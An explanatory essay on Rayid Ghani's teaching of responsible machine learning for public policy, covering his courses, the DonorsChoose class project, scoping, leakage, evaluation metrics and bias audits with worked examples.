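# Rayid Ghani's teaching of responsible machine learning for public policy

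## The courses and the case for teaching by practice

Rayid Ghani is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who teaches people to build machine learning systems for governments and nonprofits. A typical system predicts which homes are likely to give a child lead poisoning, so that a health department can inspect those homes first. Ghani's two main courses are Machine Learning for Public Policy Lab (course 94-889, "the Lab") and Machine Learning in Practice (course 10-718, "ML in Practice"). Most students arrive knowing how the algorithms work. They spend the term on the decisions around the algorithms: which problem to take on, what to compare a model with, who is harmed by its mistakes, and whether it improves anything once an agency uses it.

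Ghani came to teaching from applied work. His home page lists him as senior research scientist and director of analytics research at Accenture Labs, the consulting firm's research arm, and then as chief scientist of Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign. In *Short Bio*, he describes the campaign job as leading the use of data and technology to reach voters, donors and volunteers. A campaign has far more voters than people to call them, and many of the later class exercises involve a similar problem, in which a model ranks a long list of cases for a small staff. At the University of Chicago he then directed the Center for Data Science and Public Policy and founded the Data Science for Social Good Fellowship ("the Fellowship"), a summer programme in which trainees work on projects for public bodies and charities. He now holds a joint post in Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department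 and Heinz College, the university's school of public policy.

### The basic terms

A predictive model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases and applies to new ones. Ghani and Schierholz write this rule as a function, *F(X) = Y*, in *Machine Learning*, a textbook chapter for social scientists. *X* stands for the features, the facts known about each case at the time of prediction. *Y* is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. In the lead-poisoning example, each case is an address where an infant lives. The features might come from old inspection reports, the census and county assessor's records, and the label records whether a child's blood lead tested above a set level.

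Ghani and Schierholz stress that a model should perform well on cases it has not seen, often future ones, rather than fit the past closely. A model that is flexible enough can reproduce chance patterns in its training data and then do badly on new cases, a failure called overfitting. Much of the work goes into creating the features. Models with thousands of them are common, and most are summaries over time and space, such as the number of crimes within a given distance of an address over the past several months.

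Most models of this sort return a score, and someone has to choose a cutoff to turn scores into decisions. Suppose that inspectors can visit 250 addresses a month and choose the 250 with the highest scores. A false positive is an address on the list where no child would have been harmed, so the visit is wasted. A false negative is an address left off the list where a child is later poisoned. Because the number of visits is fixed, every false positive uses up a visit that might have gone to a missed home.

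### Who the courses are for

Ghani's *Teaching* lists Machine Learning for Public Policy classes at Chicago from 2015 to 2019, with a lab version in winter 2017, and a separate class on data analytics for campaigns in winter 2015. The introductory Chicago course was for people who wanted to learn computational methods of data analysis and apply them to policy problems, according to the description that one student copied into a public repository, *Machine Learning for Public Policy*. The course team wrote on the class repository at the University of Chicago (2019) that "there is no book that covers this topic well", and recommended one general book on data science for business and another on algorithms.

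Carnegie Mellon's versions require more background. In autumn 2020 the Lab and ML in Practice were a single class under two course numbers. *10718, 94889: Data Analysis / Machine Learning for Public Policy Lab* (Ghani and Rodolfa, 2020) lists Python and earlier graduate coursework in machine learning as requirements. It also recommends some experience with SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and with working on remote machines. Ghani taught the class over Zoom with Kit Rodolfa, a data scientist who had worked with him at Chicago. Eighteen teams worked on four projects, and each team had fifteen minutes a week to go over its work with an instructor. The Lab's teams finish with a ten-minute presentation for decision-makers instead of machine learning experts, and a report of ten to fifteen pages with the accompanying code.

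Two other courses reach people with less technical training. In 2022 Ghani and Conrad Tucker co-taught "Designing Better Human-AI Futures", a seminar for first-year students in the humanities and social sciences. Carnegie Mellon University's *Educational Offerings* lists this seminar and an executive education class on responsible AI, which Ghani teaches with Alex London, Pradeep Ravikumar and Norman Sadeh. The university gives no prerequisites for either. Ghani also co-teaches data analytics courses for government agencies.

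ML in Practice is the only one of these courses with a clear record for 2026, and William Cohen, not Ghani, taught it that spring. *10-718 ML in Practice* (Cohen, 2026) lists Ghani as the teacher for autumn 2025, and Wilder and Smith for the two terms before that. Cohen asked for a working knowledge of common machine learning methods and of Python, much as Ghani and Rodolfa had, but ran the class differently. Groups of two or three chose their own data, which could not be a standard research benchmark, and 40 per cent of the grade came from presenting and discussing research papers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Schedule for CMU 10-718* (2026) begins on 13 January and moves from problem formulation and model selection to shifting data and privacy. The course number alone therefore doesn't reliably show whether a student took Ghani's version. It is less clear whether the Lab ran in 2026, because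 Ghani's teaching page lists it as a course he typically teaches but gives no dates.

### ML in Practice in autumn 2025

In the most recent version of *10718: Machine Learning in Practice* that he taught himself, Ghani (2025) divided the term into two modules. In the first, teams of four built a complete system for one shared problem. They handed in five project updates between mid-September and late October, most a week apart, and revised their work after the instructors' comments. Each update drew on that week's or the previous week's classes. For example, students learned about baselines (what would happen without the model) on a Thursday and handed in their problem formulation and baseline the following Monday. A week later they submitted their plan for testing the model, followed by their list of features and two rounds of results.

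In the second module, teams continued with the models they had already built. Each team picked a topic such as interpretability, fairness, uncertainty or drift (when the world changes and no longer matches the data a model learned from), and applied methods from that topic to its project. The write-up had to be under four pages and explain who needed the analysis and why the team chose its methods. Ghani's questions for the results section included "Do you know if it worked?"

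Project updates made up 30 per cent of the grade and a take-home midterm exam 20 per cent. The second-module write-up and class participation counted for 15 per cent each, group presentations for 10, and a final reflection and the weekly feedback forms for 5 each.

Ghani lets students use any AI tool they like, provided they upload nothing confidential and take responsibility for what they submit. They must also be ready to tell the class what they used and how. He wants the course to resemble real work, where the rules depend on the employer and the data, but he warns that many of the tools were trained on "pretty bad ML code and practices". The posted syllabus makes no exception for the take-home midterm. That fits the aim of realism, but it means the grades mostly measure what students can produce with AI help, rather than what they understand without it. Cohen's spring rule addresses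 this more directly by requiring students to document their use of generative AI and allowing the instructor to quiz them in person to check that they understand what they handed in.

### What outsiders can use

A teacher elsewhere could rebuild much of the course from what Ghani and his colleagues post online. The autumn 2025 syllabus links to slides for most sessions, the readings and the data for the class project. The Lab's public repository holds lecture slides, copies of many readings, programming notebooks, set-up guides, and template configuration files for Triage, the modelling software that the class uses. It also has instructions for the project proposal, presentation and final report, and grading criteria for the last two. The repository has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and reuse the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence can only cover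 what the course team wrote, not the journal articles and book chapters by other people in the same folders.

Students receive and submit their assignments through Canvas, the university's closed teaching platform, so the public cannot see the detailed weekly exercises or the midterm. Class discussions are not public either, nor are the instructors' comments on student work, which may matter most in a course built on weekly revision. The 2025 syllabus links to no lecture recordings. In 2020 students watched recordings of one another's midterm presentations, and in spring 2026 Cohen let unofficial auditors watch lectures online without access to the assignments, but neither course page has a public video archive.

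### The argument from medical residency

The fullest case for teaching by practice comes from Rodolfa, Gee and colleagues (2019) in *A Clinical Approach to Training Effective Data Scientists*, which Ghani co-wrote while at Chicago. They observe that most people who take advanced degrees in data science go on to practical jobs, yet the degrees concentrate on theory and already cleaned data. Final-year capstone projects help, but universities run them unevenly. They also cite an employer survey by a working group of the American Statistical Association, which found new hires short of communication skills and practical experience.

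Their model for reform is medical training. A century ago a medical student's practical experience depended on the whims of the instructor, and a young surgeon might graduate without having performed an operation. Residency, supervised hospital work for new doctors, made that experience standard and gave trainees more responsibility as they advanced. Psychology and, later, schoolteaching adopted similar schemes. Rodolfa, De Unanue and colleagues removed the medical comparison from the title for the journal version, *An Experience-Centered Approach to Training Effective Data Scientists* (2019). Rodolfa and Ghani used medicine again in the title of a separate article, *Taking Our Medicine*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2021.

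The paper lists six domains where a data scientist must be competent: problem definition, data preparation, modelling and analysis, evaluating results, professional ethics, and communication. It argues that existing degrees teach only modelling methods well, which are just part of one domain. The other domains include skills that are hard to learn from lectures. Ethics, for example, involves resisting a manager who wants a more flattering reading of the data, as well as measuring bias. Evaluation continues after an agency starts using a model, because performance can decay. Communication includes persuading people to use the work.

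In a lead poisoning project the authors describe, missing values in a set of child nutrition records led the analysts to an error in how the data had been exported. The analysts also traced a sharp drop in the number of blood tests in records more than 17 years old to a change in testing policy, which limited how far back the training data could go. A student working with a clean classroom dataset would have met neither problem. The analysts also had to revise earlier decisions as they learned more, which is why the authors object to teaching the stages as separate courses in a fixed order.

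They propose a three-year master's degree. After a summer of mathematics and programming, first-year students take most of their classes alongside three "project sprints" of three months each, built from real problems and data. They spend the next summer as interns with a company, agency or nonprofit, and then work on that partner's problem for two years. In the second year, classes drop to between three and six hours a week and cover what the projects require at the time. Third-year students mentor newer students and deal more directly with the partner, who sits on the committee at the final oral defence. The programme would be expensive, since they want project managers, engineers to run the servers, and practising data scientists employed full time as mentors on permanent funding. They would keep teams to three or four because they saw members of larger groups in the Fellowship retreat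 into separate tasks. For universities that cannot offer the full degree, they suggest an optional track or a certificate within an existing one.

The analogy with medical residency is weaker evidence than it sounds. Rodolfa and colleagues concede that residency has been standard for so long that "no data seem to exist to speak to its impact", and they rely on its reputation instead. Harvard Medical School's *Shaping the Future of Medical Education through Data-Driven Learning* reports a strong association between the quality of residency training and the later outcomes of graduates' patients, but this compares better residencies with worse ones and cannot show how doctors would perform without any. Stronger trainees may also get into stronger programmes. Residency also follows a full medical degree, whereas the proposed master's would teach theory and practice together.

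Rodolfa and colleagues cite some computing and introductory data science courses that gained from tying lessons to real projects, and their own impression from the Fellowship that students learn a method better when they already need it. Timbers and Çetinkaya-Rundel (2026) likewise make "Teach data science by doing data analysis" their first rule in *Ten simple rules for teaching data science*, based on classroom experience. I think this is decent support for including projects in a course, but almost no support for the claim that a three-year residency beats a conventional degree. Rodolfa and colleagues recognized this lack of evidence and suggested running the residency track beside an ordinary one and following the graduates of both. Even then, students who chose the longer track might differ from the rest at the outset.

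Ghani's own courses could not settle the question either, because they are much smaller than the proposal. ML in Practice in autumn 2025 ran from late August to early December, with two 80-minute classes a week, about as long as one first-year sprint. It kept the proposal's small teams and close timing of lessons and project work, but students had no partner to negotiate with. They worked with real records from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers, but the staff member who was supposed to act on their predictions was fictional.

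## Choosing the problem and testing the model

Ghani gave the students in his 2025 course a ready-made goal and decision. On a real project, someone has to settle both first, a process called scoping. The course takes its approach from *Scoping Data (for Social Good) Projects*, a Data Science for Social Good guide that draws on more than 100 projects by the Fellowship and Ghani's centre at Chicago. Scoping has four steps: goals, actions, data and analysis. Teams consider privacy, transparency, equity and accountability at every step, and return to earlier steps as they learn more. They start a project only if the problem matters, data could help with it, and the organisation is ready to act on the results.

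### The four steps

Most organisations begin with a goal that is too vague to measure, such as improving education. The guide's example of a precise goal comes from presidential campaigns. A campaign needs at least 270 electoral votes, and any beyond that make no difference to who wins, so it should maximise its chance of reaching 270 rather than its total votes or the number of states it wins. The right goal is less obvious for inspection agencies. They often ask for a model that finds more violations per visit, but they want fewer violations overall, including at sites they will never visit, and a higher hit rate may not achieve that.

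Next the team lists the actions the organisation can take, such as inspecting a home or enrolling a student in an after-school programme. Because staff already know how to carry out existing actions, Data Science for Social Good recommends improving those before inventing new ones. It gives low priority to most analysis that informs no action.

Data comes third because teams that start with the data often produce analysis that nobody can act on, or that has little to do with the goal. A team also can't tell whether its data is suitable until it knows what decision the data will inform. Choosing individual students requires records on individual students, and a decision that staff make every day requires data updated every day. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) likewise advise defining the problem before looking at any data.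 They warn against training a model on whatever outcome the records happen to contain and going ahead if the model is accurate enough.

In the last step, the team chooses the type of analysis: describing the past, detecting current events, predicting future ones, optimizing a schedule, or finding out how to change behaviour. The team also plans how to check the results, first on historical data and then in a field trial. UChicago DSSG's *Project Scoping*, the worksheet that accompanies the guide, has spaces to record who owns each dataset, how they store it, whether its identifiers link to other sources, and what further data the team would ideally want. It includes the reminder that "the analysis is not the goal of the project". Teams in the Lab attach a completed worksheet to their project proposals.

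ML in Practice teaches students to put the problem before the data but gives them less chance to do so. The instructor had already chosen both for their project, and according to the schedule in *10718*, their assignment on getting to know the data was due on the day of the scoping class.

### Rewriting a goal in Chicago

The Chicago Department of Public Health wanted to make its lead inspections more effective. The team changed the goal from finding the homes most likely to contain lead hazards to finding hazards in homes with an at-risk child, before the child was exposed. Removing lead from a home protects a child only if one lives there or will later. In the final version, the model would predict which children were at high risk of future poisoning, instead of which homes had hazards, and the team would target those children's homes.

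Rodolfa and colleagues describe how analysts turned this into a ranking task for a computer. The inspection team planned its work monthly, so each month the model would score every house with a child under 12 months old. The analysts judged the model by its precision at top k, the share of the k highest-ranked cases that turn out to have the predicted outcome. They set k to 250, the number of inspections in a month, so the order of addresses below the top 250 did not affect the result.

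The team considered ethical questions from the start. The records included children's health information, so the team agreed to do all the analysis on the health department's secure server. They also wanted the list to represent underserved communities, so they checked for this as well as for precision.

### Deciding whom to help

Schools often come to a scoping meeting asking which students are unlikely to graduate on time. Data Science for Social Good asks them why they want to know. A student with a 5 per cent risk of not graduating is probably easier to help than one with a 95 per cent risk, who may need far more support. A school that wants to raise its average graduation rate might therefore concentrate on students at lower risk. A school that wants to help the worst-off students might try to improve the chances of the bottom 10 per cent, or to narrow the gap between the top and bottom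 quarters of the class.

Each goal could produce a different list from the same records, and no measure of accuracy can show which list is right. The school also has to decide which mistakes it would rather make. It will spend money on some students who would have graduated anyway if it tries to reach everyone who might need help, but it will miss some who need help if it chooses only those it is sure about. The guide treats these as policy decisions for the school's leaders, with analysts estimating the consequences of each choice.

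### The DonorsChoose project

On DonorsChoose, teachers request items such as books, lab equipment and field trips. If a request has not reached its target after four months, it expires and the teacher gets nothing. About a third of requests fail. In the class exercise, DonorsChoose has hired a reviewer who helps teachers improve their postings but has time for only 10 per cent of each day's requests. Students build a model to choose that 10 per cent.

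The unit of prediction is one request on the day a teacher posts it, so the model can use only facts available that day. The label records whether the request expired without reaching its target. Ghani's course page separates these choices from scoping, because students must explore the data before they can define the label and features exactly.

The baseline should be what the reviewer would do without the model, which Ghani warns is very rarely a random choice. An expert would probably use a rule of thumb, such as reviewing the requests for the largest sums, or the organisation might already use an older statistical model. Suppose that teachers post 200 requests in a day, about 67 of which will fail without help, and the reviewer can read 20. The figures below are invented.

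| How the reviewer picks 20 requests | Requests on the list that would fail | Precision at top 20 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 14 | 70% | 21% |
| Simple rule | 11 | 55% | 16% |
| At random | about 7 | about 35% | about 10% |

The model finds twice as many requests in trouble as a random list does, but only three more a day than the simple rule. DonorsChoose would have to decide whether those three justify the cost of building and maintaining a model. Simple rules can be hard to beat. Liu and colleagues cite the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers used survey data to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades. Machine learning models did about as well as simple benchmarks that used a few well-chosen facts. In a study of school dropout, information about schools and districts was as effective for targeting help as risk scores for individual students.

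Recall, the share of all failing requests that the list includes, is low in every row because the reviewer has so little time. Even a perfect list of 20 would include only 30 per cent of the 67 failures. A second reviewer might therefore achieve more than a better model. If only half of the 40 requests the two reviewers read were heading for failure, they would still reach 20 failures, compared with the 14 on the model's list. Liu and colleagues also report research suggesting that where resources are very scarce, adding more typically does more good than targeting them better.

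### Keeping the future out of the model

Introductory classes often teach students to test models on unseen cases with cross-validation, which shuffles all the records and divides them into groups. The analyst trains a model on all but one group, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. If the records cover several years, shuffling lets a model learn from later requests and then "predict" earlier ones. Temporal validation avoids this by training on earlier data and testing on later data, as the organisation would have to do in practice.

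If DonorsChoose builds a model on 1 January, the training data has to stop at about 1 September, because a request can stay open for four months. A request that a teacher posted in mid-October can stay open until mid-February, so on 1 January it has no final outcome unless donors have already met its target. A student working with the records years later can see how the request ended, but that outcome can't be used to train a model built on 1 January. Keeping only the October requests that had already succeeded would be worse than leaving them all out, because the model would learn that October requests never fail.

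Students can then test the model on requests posted in January, whose outcomes were all known by the end of May. They can repeat the exercise as if building the model on 1 February, 1 March and so on. This gives them a score for each date, and a model with a slightly lower average may be a better choice if its scores vary less. Ghani spent part of an October class on this trade-off between performance and stability.

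Using the outcome of the October request would be leakage. Ghani, Walsh and Wang (2020), in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*, define leakage as training a model on data it would not have when making real predictions. The model then performs better in tests than it will in use. Their list comes from their own projects, and most of the entries involve time.

The simplest leak is a feature that gives away the label, such as the total a request in the DonorsChoose data had raised by its closing date. Such a feature is often easy to catch because the model's results are perfect, but one that only approximates the label may raise the score by a believable amount. Preparing the data can also cause leaks. If a student fills in missing values with an average from the whole dataset, the training records will contain information from the test period. Another leak occurs when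 an event enters the database a month after it happens, because a historical copy then shows it on a date when nobody could have seen it.

Ghani and colleagues also describe a leak that no way of splitting the data can prevent. People who know how events turned out may choose features and models that suit those events. The group calls this a grey area because a project needs its experts' knowledge and there is no clean way to remove the hindsight from it.

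### Why the course assigns a case against AUC

Many analysts compare models by AUC, or "area under the curve". To draw the curve for DonorsChoose, an analyst would take each possible cutoff on the model's scores and plot the share of failing requests above it against the share of successful requests above it. If there are no ties, the area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen failing request has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

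The required reading for the class on performance metrics, *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), argues that the measure hides a policy choice. Any cutoff implies a judgement about which errors matter more, but AUC combines all the cutoffs into one number before anyone has made that judgement. The paper also shows that the model with the higher AUC can make worse decisions, depending on how many cases staff can handle. In one example, two models rank the same ten cases, five of which have the outcome. Model A has an AUC of 0.84 and model B has 0.64. If staff can act on five cases, B's list contains four correct ones and A's contains three. If they can act on only three, A's list contains three correct ones and B's contains two.

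*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) replies directly to that critique. It accuses Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues of making technical errors, treating accuracy as the gold standard, and blaming AUC for problems that any metric would have. The last point is somewhat persuasive, since precision at top k also varies by chance when k is small. But the course has a simpler reason to prefer precision at top k. The DonorsChoose reviewer will read only 20 requests, so the order of the other 180 doesn't affect the day's work.

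### Who is at risk and who would benefit

Precision at top k measures how many requests on the list would fail, but not how many the reviewer could save. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then make decisions about them. They examined eight such systems, including tools for bail, child welfare and student dropout, and found at least partial evidence of seven flaws in each. They concluded that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them.

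One of the seven flaws is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is very likely to leave school because the family is moving to another city. Extra tutoring would do little for this student but might do a lot for someone at lower risk who is struggling in class. They say they have not come across a single policy problem as simple as deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a comparison defenders of prediction sometimes use because that decision requires only a forecast of rain.

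Let *Y(0)* be 1 if a request would fail without a review and 0 if it would succeed, and let *Y(1)* be the same outcome with a review. *X* stands for the facts known on the day of posting, and *E* for an average over requests with those facts. A risk model ranks requests by *E[Y(0) | X]*, the chance of failure without a review. To prevent the most failures, the reviewer would need a ranking by *E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]*, which is how much a review lowers that chance.

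Suppose, again with invented figures, that one list holds 20 requests that each have a 90 per cent chance of failing, which a review cuts to 85 per cent. Another holds 20 that each have a 50 per cent chance, which a review cuts to 30 per cent. The first list has much higher precision, but reviewing it prevents one failure on average, compared with four for the second.

How far risk and benefit diverge depends on the programme. Liu and colleagues describe a US scheme that required unemployed people to attend job services if a model predicted they would stay on benefits for a long time. The predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, Illinois, by contrast, their estimates suggest that supervised release before trial prevented somewhat more missed court dates among higher-risk defendants, though the effect also differed by race. They accept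 that ranking people by risk can be justified, for example by a moral commitment to help the worst off first. Risk is also easier to estimate than benefit. Liu's co-authors include all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*.

Scoping partly answers the objection. A team that has to name its action can at least ask whether the action would work for the people on the list, a question that comes up in the graduation example. In the guide's campaign example, analysts go further. They predict who supports the candidate and who is unlikely to vote, then run experiments to learn what persuades those people to turn out. Ghani and his co-authors raise the same doubt about their own work in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025), where the people at highest risk of returning to jail might need more than the outreach could offer. But a scoping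 meeting can't settle the question, because that takes evidence about what happens to similar cases with and without help.

The DonorsChoose assignment doesn't address this problem. It asks students to find the requests that "most need the help", and treats these as the requests least likely to reach their targets. But a request for an expensive instrument may fail however well the teacher describes it, while a cheap request with a confusing description might need only an hour's editing. Students can't measure how much a review would help each request, because the data contains no reviewed requests. They can state the assumption and propose a field trial to test it. They could also suggest that the reviewer choose by lottery from the requests above some level of risk. Wang and colleagues recommend such partial lotteries for scarce resources. Comparing the winners with the losers would show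 how much a review helps.

The broader charge of illegitimacy is weaker here. Wang and colleagues demand less justification when the stakes are low and when a system distributes opportunities rather than burdens. At worst, the model sends the reviewer to the wrong request, which leaves the other teachers no worse off than they were before DonorsChoose hired a reviewer.

Requests that the reviewer saved would be recorded as successes, which could also mislead the model. If it were retrained on those records, it could learn that similar requests are safe. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that made this mistake with asthma patients. It rated them as less likely to be readmitted because doctors had often sent them to intensive care, where they received better treatment.

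## Auditing a model for bias

A list with high precision can still leave out most of the people in one group who need help. Ghani's students check for this with a bias audit, which compares a model's errors across groups. The Lab's posted instructions require the audit in the final presentation and the report, and instructors grade teams on whether they chose the right groups and measure for their project.

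A team first names the groups it will compare, such as people of different races or homes in richer and poorer areas. It then decides which mistake would hurt people, given what the agency will do with the model's list. The team chooses a measure based on that mistake and calculates it for each group. It then divides each group's result by a reference group's result and judges whether the ratio is too far from 1.

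### Two kinds of mistake

Most audits in the courses use one of two measures, calculated separately for each group:

*Recall = TP / (TP + FN)*

*False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)*

People on the list are true positives (*TP*) if they turn out to have the predicted outcome and false positives (*FP*) if they don't. People left off the list are false negatives (*FN*) if they turn out to have the outcome and true negatives (*TN*) if they don't.

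When an agency offers help, the people harmed are those who need it but don't get on the list. If help is scarce, many people in need will miss out whichever model the agency uses. Comparing recall across groups shows whether people in need had the same chance of getting on the list in each group. The false negative rate, which is 1 minus recall, holds the same information but can make a large gap look small. If a small programme reaches 2 per cent of those in need in one group and 1 per cent in another, the false negative rates are 98 and 99 per cent.

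False positives matter more when the agency punishes people, because a defendant wrongly rated as dangerous may be denied bail. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones, although precision was similar.

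### Aequitas and the fairness tree

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes the open-source audit tool of the same name, which Ghani's group released in May 2018. Programmers can run the tool from their own code, and other people can use a web page. The group wanted data scientists to audit every candidate model before choosing one, and policymakers to do their own audit before accepting it. In version 1.0.0, Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) added ways to correct a model's predictions.

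The teaching notebook *Bias and Fairness* divides an Aequitas audit into three steps, which are to define the groups, calculate the disparities, and assert fairness. For the last step, the user sets a tolerance *τ*, and a group passes if the ratio of its rate to the reference group's lies between *τ* and 1/*τ*. The common "80 per cent rule" sets *τ* at 0.8, so ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 pass. The reference can be the largest group, a historically favoured one, or the one with the lowest rate. The choice can change the result when there are more than two groups. Groups with ratios of 0.8 and 1.25 would both pass, but the second group's rate is 56 per cent higher than the first's, so it would fail if the first were the reference.

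Before the release, data scientists and policymakers who tried the tool complained that it had too many measures and no guidance on choosing between them. The group and some policymakers then designed the "fairness tree", a chart for choosing a measure. The user first says whether the action helps or punishes people. For punishment, the tree leads to false positives as a share of the people selected, of the people who shouldn't be selected, or of the whole group. For help, it leads to false negatives as a share of the people not selected, of everyone in need, or of the whole group. If a helpful programme can reach only a small fraction of those in need, the tree leads to recall.

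Even the first choice, between punishment and help, can be difficult. Saleiro and colleagues give housing inspections as an example of punishment, because landlords may have to pay fines and repair costs. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021), Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani count housing inspections in San Jose as help, because the inspections protect tenants. Both descriptions are accurate, so the user has to decide whose interests come first.

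The group also changed its measure for a project in Los Angeles. The City Attorney's Office wanted to prepare social service plans for people likely to return with another minor offence, but had time to prepare only about 150. Saleiro and colleagues audited what appears to be the same project, though they don't name the city. They measured the false omission rate, the share of people left off the list who do return, and found it was 5.6 per cent for African Americans and 3.5 per cent for white people.

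In the later study, Rodolfa and colleagues rejected the false omission rate as a measure. A list of 150 leaves off nearly all of the 415,614 people in the data, so each group's false omission rate is almost the same as its overall rate of return, regardless of whom the model selects. When they compared recall instead, black and white people had similar recall and Hispanic people were under-represented. An office that relied on the first audit could have tried to correct the wrong gap.

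Saleiro and colleagues conclude that the models they audited were mostly less biased than the methods agencies already used. Their figures from an HIV clinic, which wanted to find patients likely to drop out of care, support this only in part. The model's false omission rate was 8.9 per cent for men and 5.7 per cent for women, compared with 10 and 6.4 per cent under rules meant to mimic a clinician's judgement. The model missed fewer patients of both sexes, but the ratio of the men's rate to the women's stayed at about 1.6. The gap between white and African American patients narrowed, from a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.2.

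### A worked example

Suppose an agency can help 100 of 2,000 people. The figures in this example are invented. Group A has 1,220 people, of whom 120 need help, and group B has 780, of whom 80 need help.

| | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One cut-off for everyone** | | | |
| Places on the list | 70 | 30 | |
| People in need on the list | 48 | 16 | |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
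| False positive rate | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| **Separate cut-offs** | | | |
| Places on the list | 50 | 50 | |
| People in need on the list | 36 | 24 | |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| False positive rate | 0.013 | 0.037 | 2.9 |

With one cut-off, a person in need in group B is half as likely to get help as a similar person in group A. This ratio of 0.5 fails the 80 per cent rule. If the list were for fines instead, and the model predicted who had broken a rule, the same numbers would pass an audit of false positive rates, because 2 per cent of the innocent people in each group would be on the list.

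The agency can equalise recall by raising the cut-off for group A and lowering it for group B, which moves 20 places from group A to group B. Of the 20 people who lose their places, 12 needed help, compared with 8 of the 20 who gain them, so precision falls from 64 to 60 per cent. Instead of taking places away from anyone, the agency could add places for group B until its recall also reached 0.40. It would need to find 16 more people in need, which would take about 40 extra places if 8 in every 20 people added still needed help.

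Equalising recall has also opened a gap in false positive rates. This matters little for an offer of help, but it would be serious for fines. The measures are tied together. If *p* is the share of a group with the predicted outcome, then:

*False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall*

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates (*p*), their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives. An agency usually can't equalise every measure, so it has to choose which ones to equalise.

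### What equal recall costs

In Los Angeles, using a separate cut-off for each group reduced precision from 72.7 to 70.7 per cent, or three fewer correct selections on a list of 150. The office could instead have expanded the list to 218, which would have brought every group's recall close to the highest group's without dropping anyone.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested whether the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is usually this small. They used data from three projects with government partners and from DonorsChoose.

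| Project | Predicted outcome | Cases | Places on the list | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 61,192 people | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| San Jose, California | Housing violation within a year | 4,593 properties | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| El Salvador | Student doesn't return next year | 801,242 students | 10,000 | Students old for their grade, and others |
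| DonorsChoose | Request not funded within four months | 210,310 requests | 1,000 | School poverty |

For each project, the researchers worked out how many places each group needed for equal recall in one period, then used those numbers in a later period. They repeated this test over five to ten periods per project. Choosing the numbers in advance is harder than equalising recall on data whose outcomes are already known, but an agency would have to do it.

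Every project had a sizeable gap before the correction. In Johnson County, recall was 40 to 100 per cent higher for white people than for Black people. Separate cut-offs brought the two close to equal, though results for the smaller Hispanic group varied more. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four projects, and none of the changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). When the researchers tried shorter and longer lists in Johnson County, precision again barely changed.

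They suggest that scarcity explains the result. When far more people need help than the list can hold, those just below the cut-off are almost as likely to need it as those just above, so swapping them only slightly reduces the number of people on the list who need help. They expect a larger reduction where an agency can help a larger share of those in need, or where the model is much less accurate for one group. The worked example has the second problem, since the people added from group B were less likely to need help than the people they replaced.

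The small size of the changes is better evidence than the p-values, because a test on five or ten periods could easily miss a modest difference. The study covers only settings where help is scarce, uses one measure of fairness, and doesn't test combinations such as race and sex together. Outsiders can rerun only the DonorsChoose part, because the other data is confidential. Still, the evidence is strong enough that students doing a class project on DonorsChoose shouldn't assume a fairer list must be much worse.

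### Which corrections work

Lamba and colleagues used the same four projects to compare ways of reducing bias before, during and after training. Their study is not an independent check on the first one because it uses the same data and comes from the same research group.

The simplest way to try to reduce bias is to delete the sensitive attribute, such as race, before training. Policymakers and students often suggest this, but other features can carry much of the same information. Deleting the attribute narrowed the gap somewhat for DonorsChoose and El Salvador, made no difference in San Jose and slightly widened the gap in Johnson County. Changing the mix of training examples was also unreliable. None of the six mixes the researchers tried produced fair results in San Jose or Johnson County, and one left no high-poverty schools on the DonorsChoose list.

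The researchers also used a training method that penalises unequal false negative rates. It helped slightly in three projects but widened the gap in El Salvador. They think this is because the method equalises errors at its own cut-off, while the agency uses a different cut-off to get a list of fixed length.

After training, an analyst can pick the fairest of many models. For DonorsChoose, this removed the gap between groups but cut precision by nearly half. Setting a separate cut-off for each group worked in all four projects, with negligible loss of precision. Also choosing a separate model for each group added complexity but no clear gain. In San Jose, which had the least data, training those models separately reduced precision and reversed the gap.

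### Objections to separate cut-offs

Two people with the same score can get different treatment under separate cut-offs, which some critics consider unfair in itself. Rodolfa and colleagues reply that choosing a fairer but less accurate model has the same effect, only less visibly, since someone whom the more accurate model would have put on the list loses a place. This is a good answer to people who prefer that alternative, but it doesn't address the view that the agency should always help the people with the highest scores.

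In the United States, adjusting an algorithm's results by race after the fact might also be illegal. Rodolfa and colleagues cite a suggestion by Kroll and co-authors that the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Ricci v. DeStefano* might forbid it. In that case, a city threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because the results differed by race. Other legal scholars disagree, arguing that the harm lay in taking back something people had already earned, so an agency could still change an algorithm for future decisions. *Ricci* was also an employment case, and it is uncertain whether it applies to social services.

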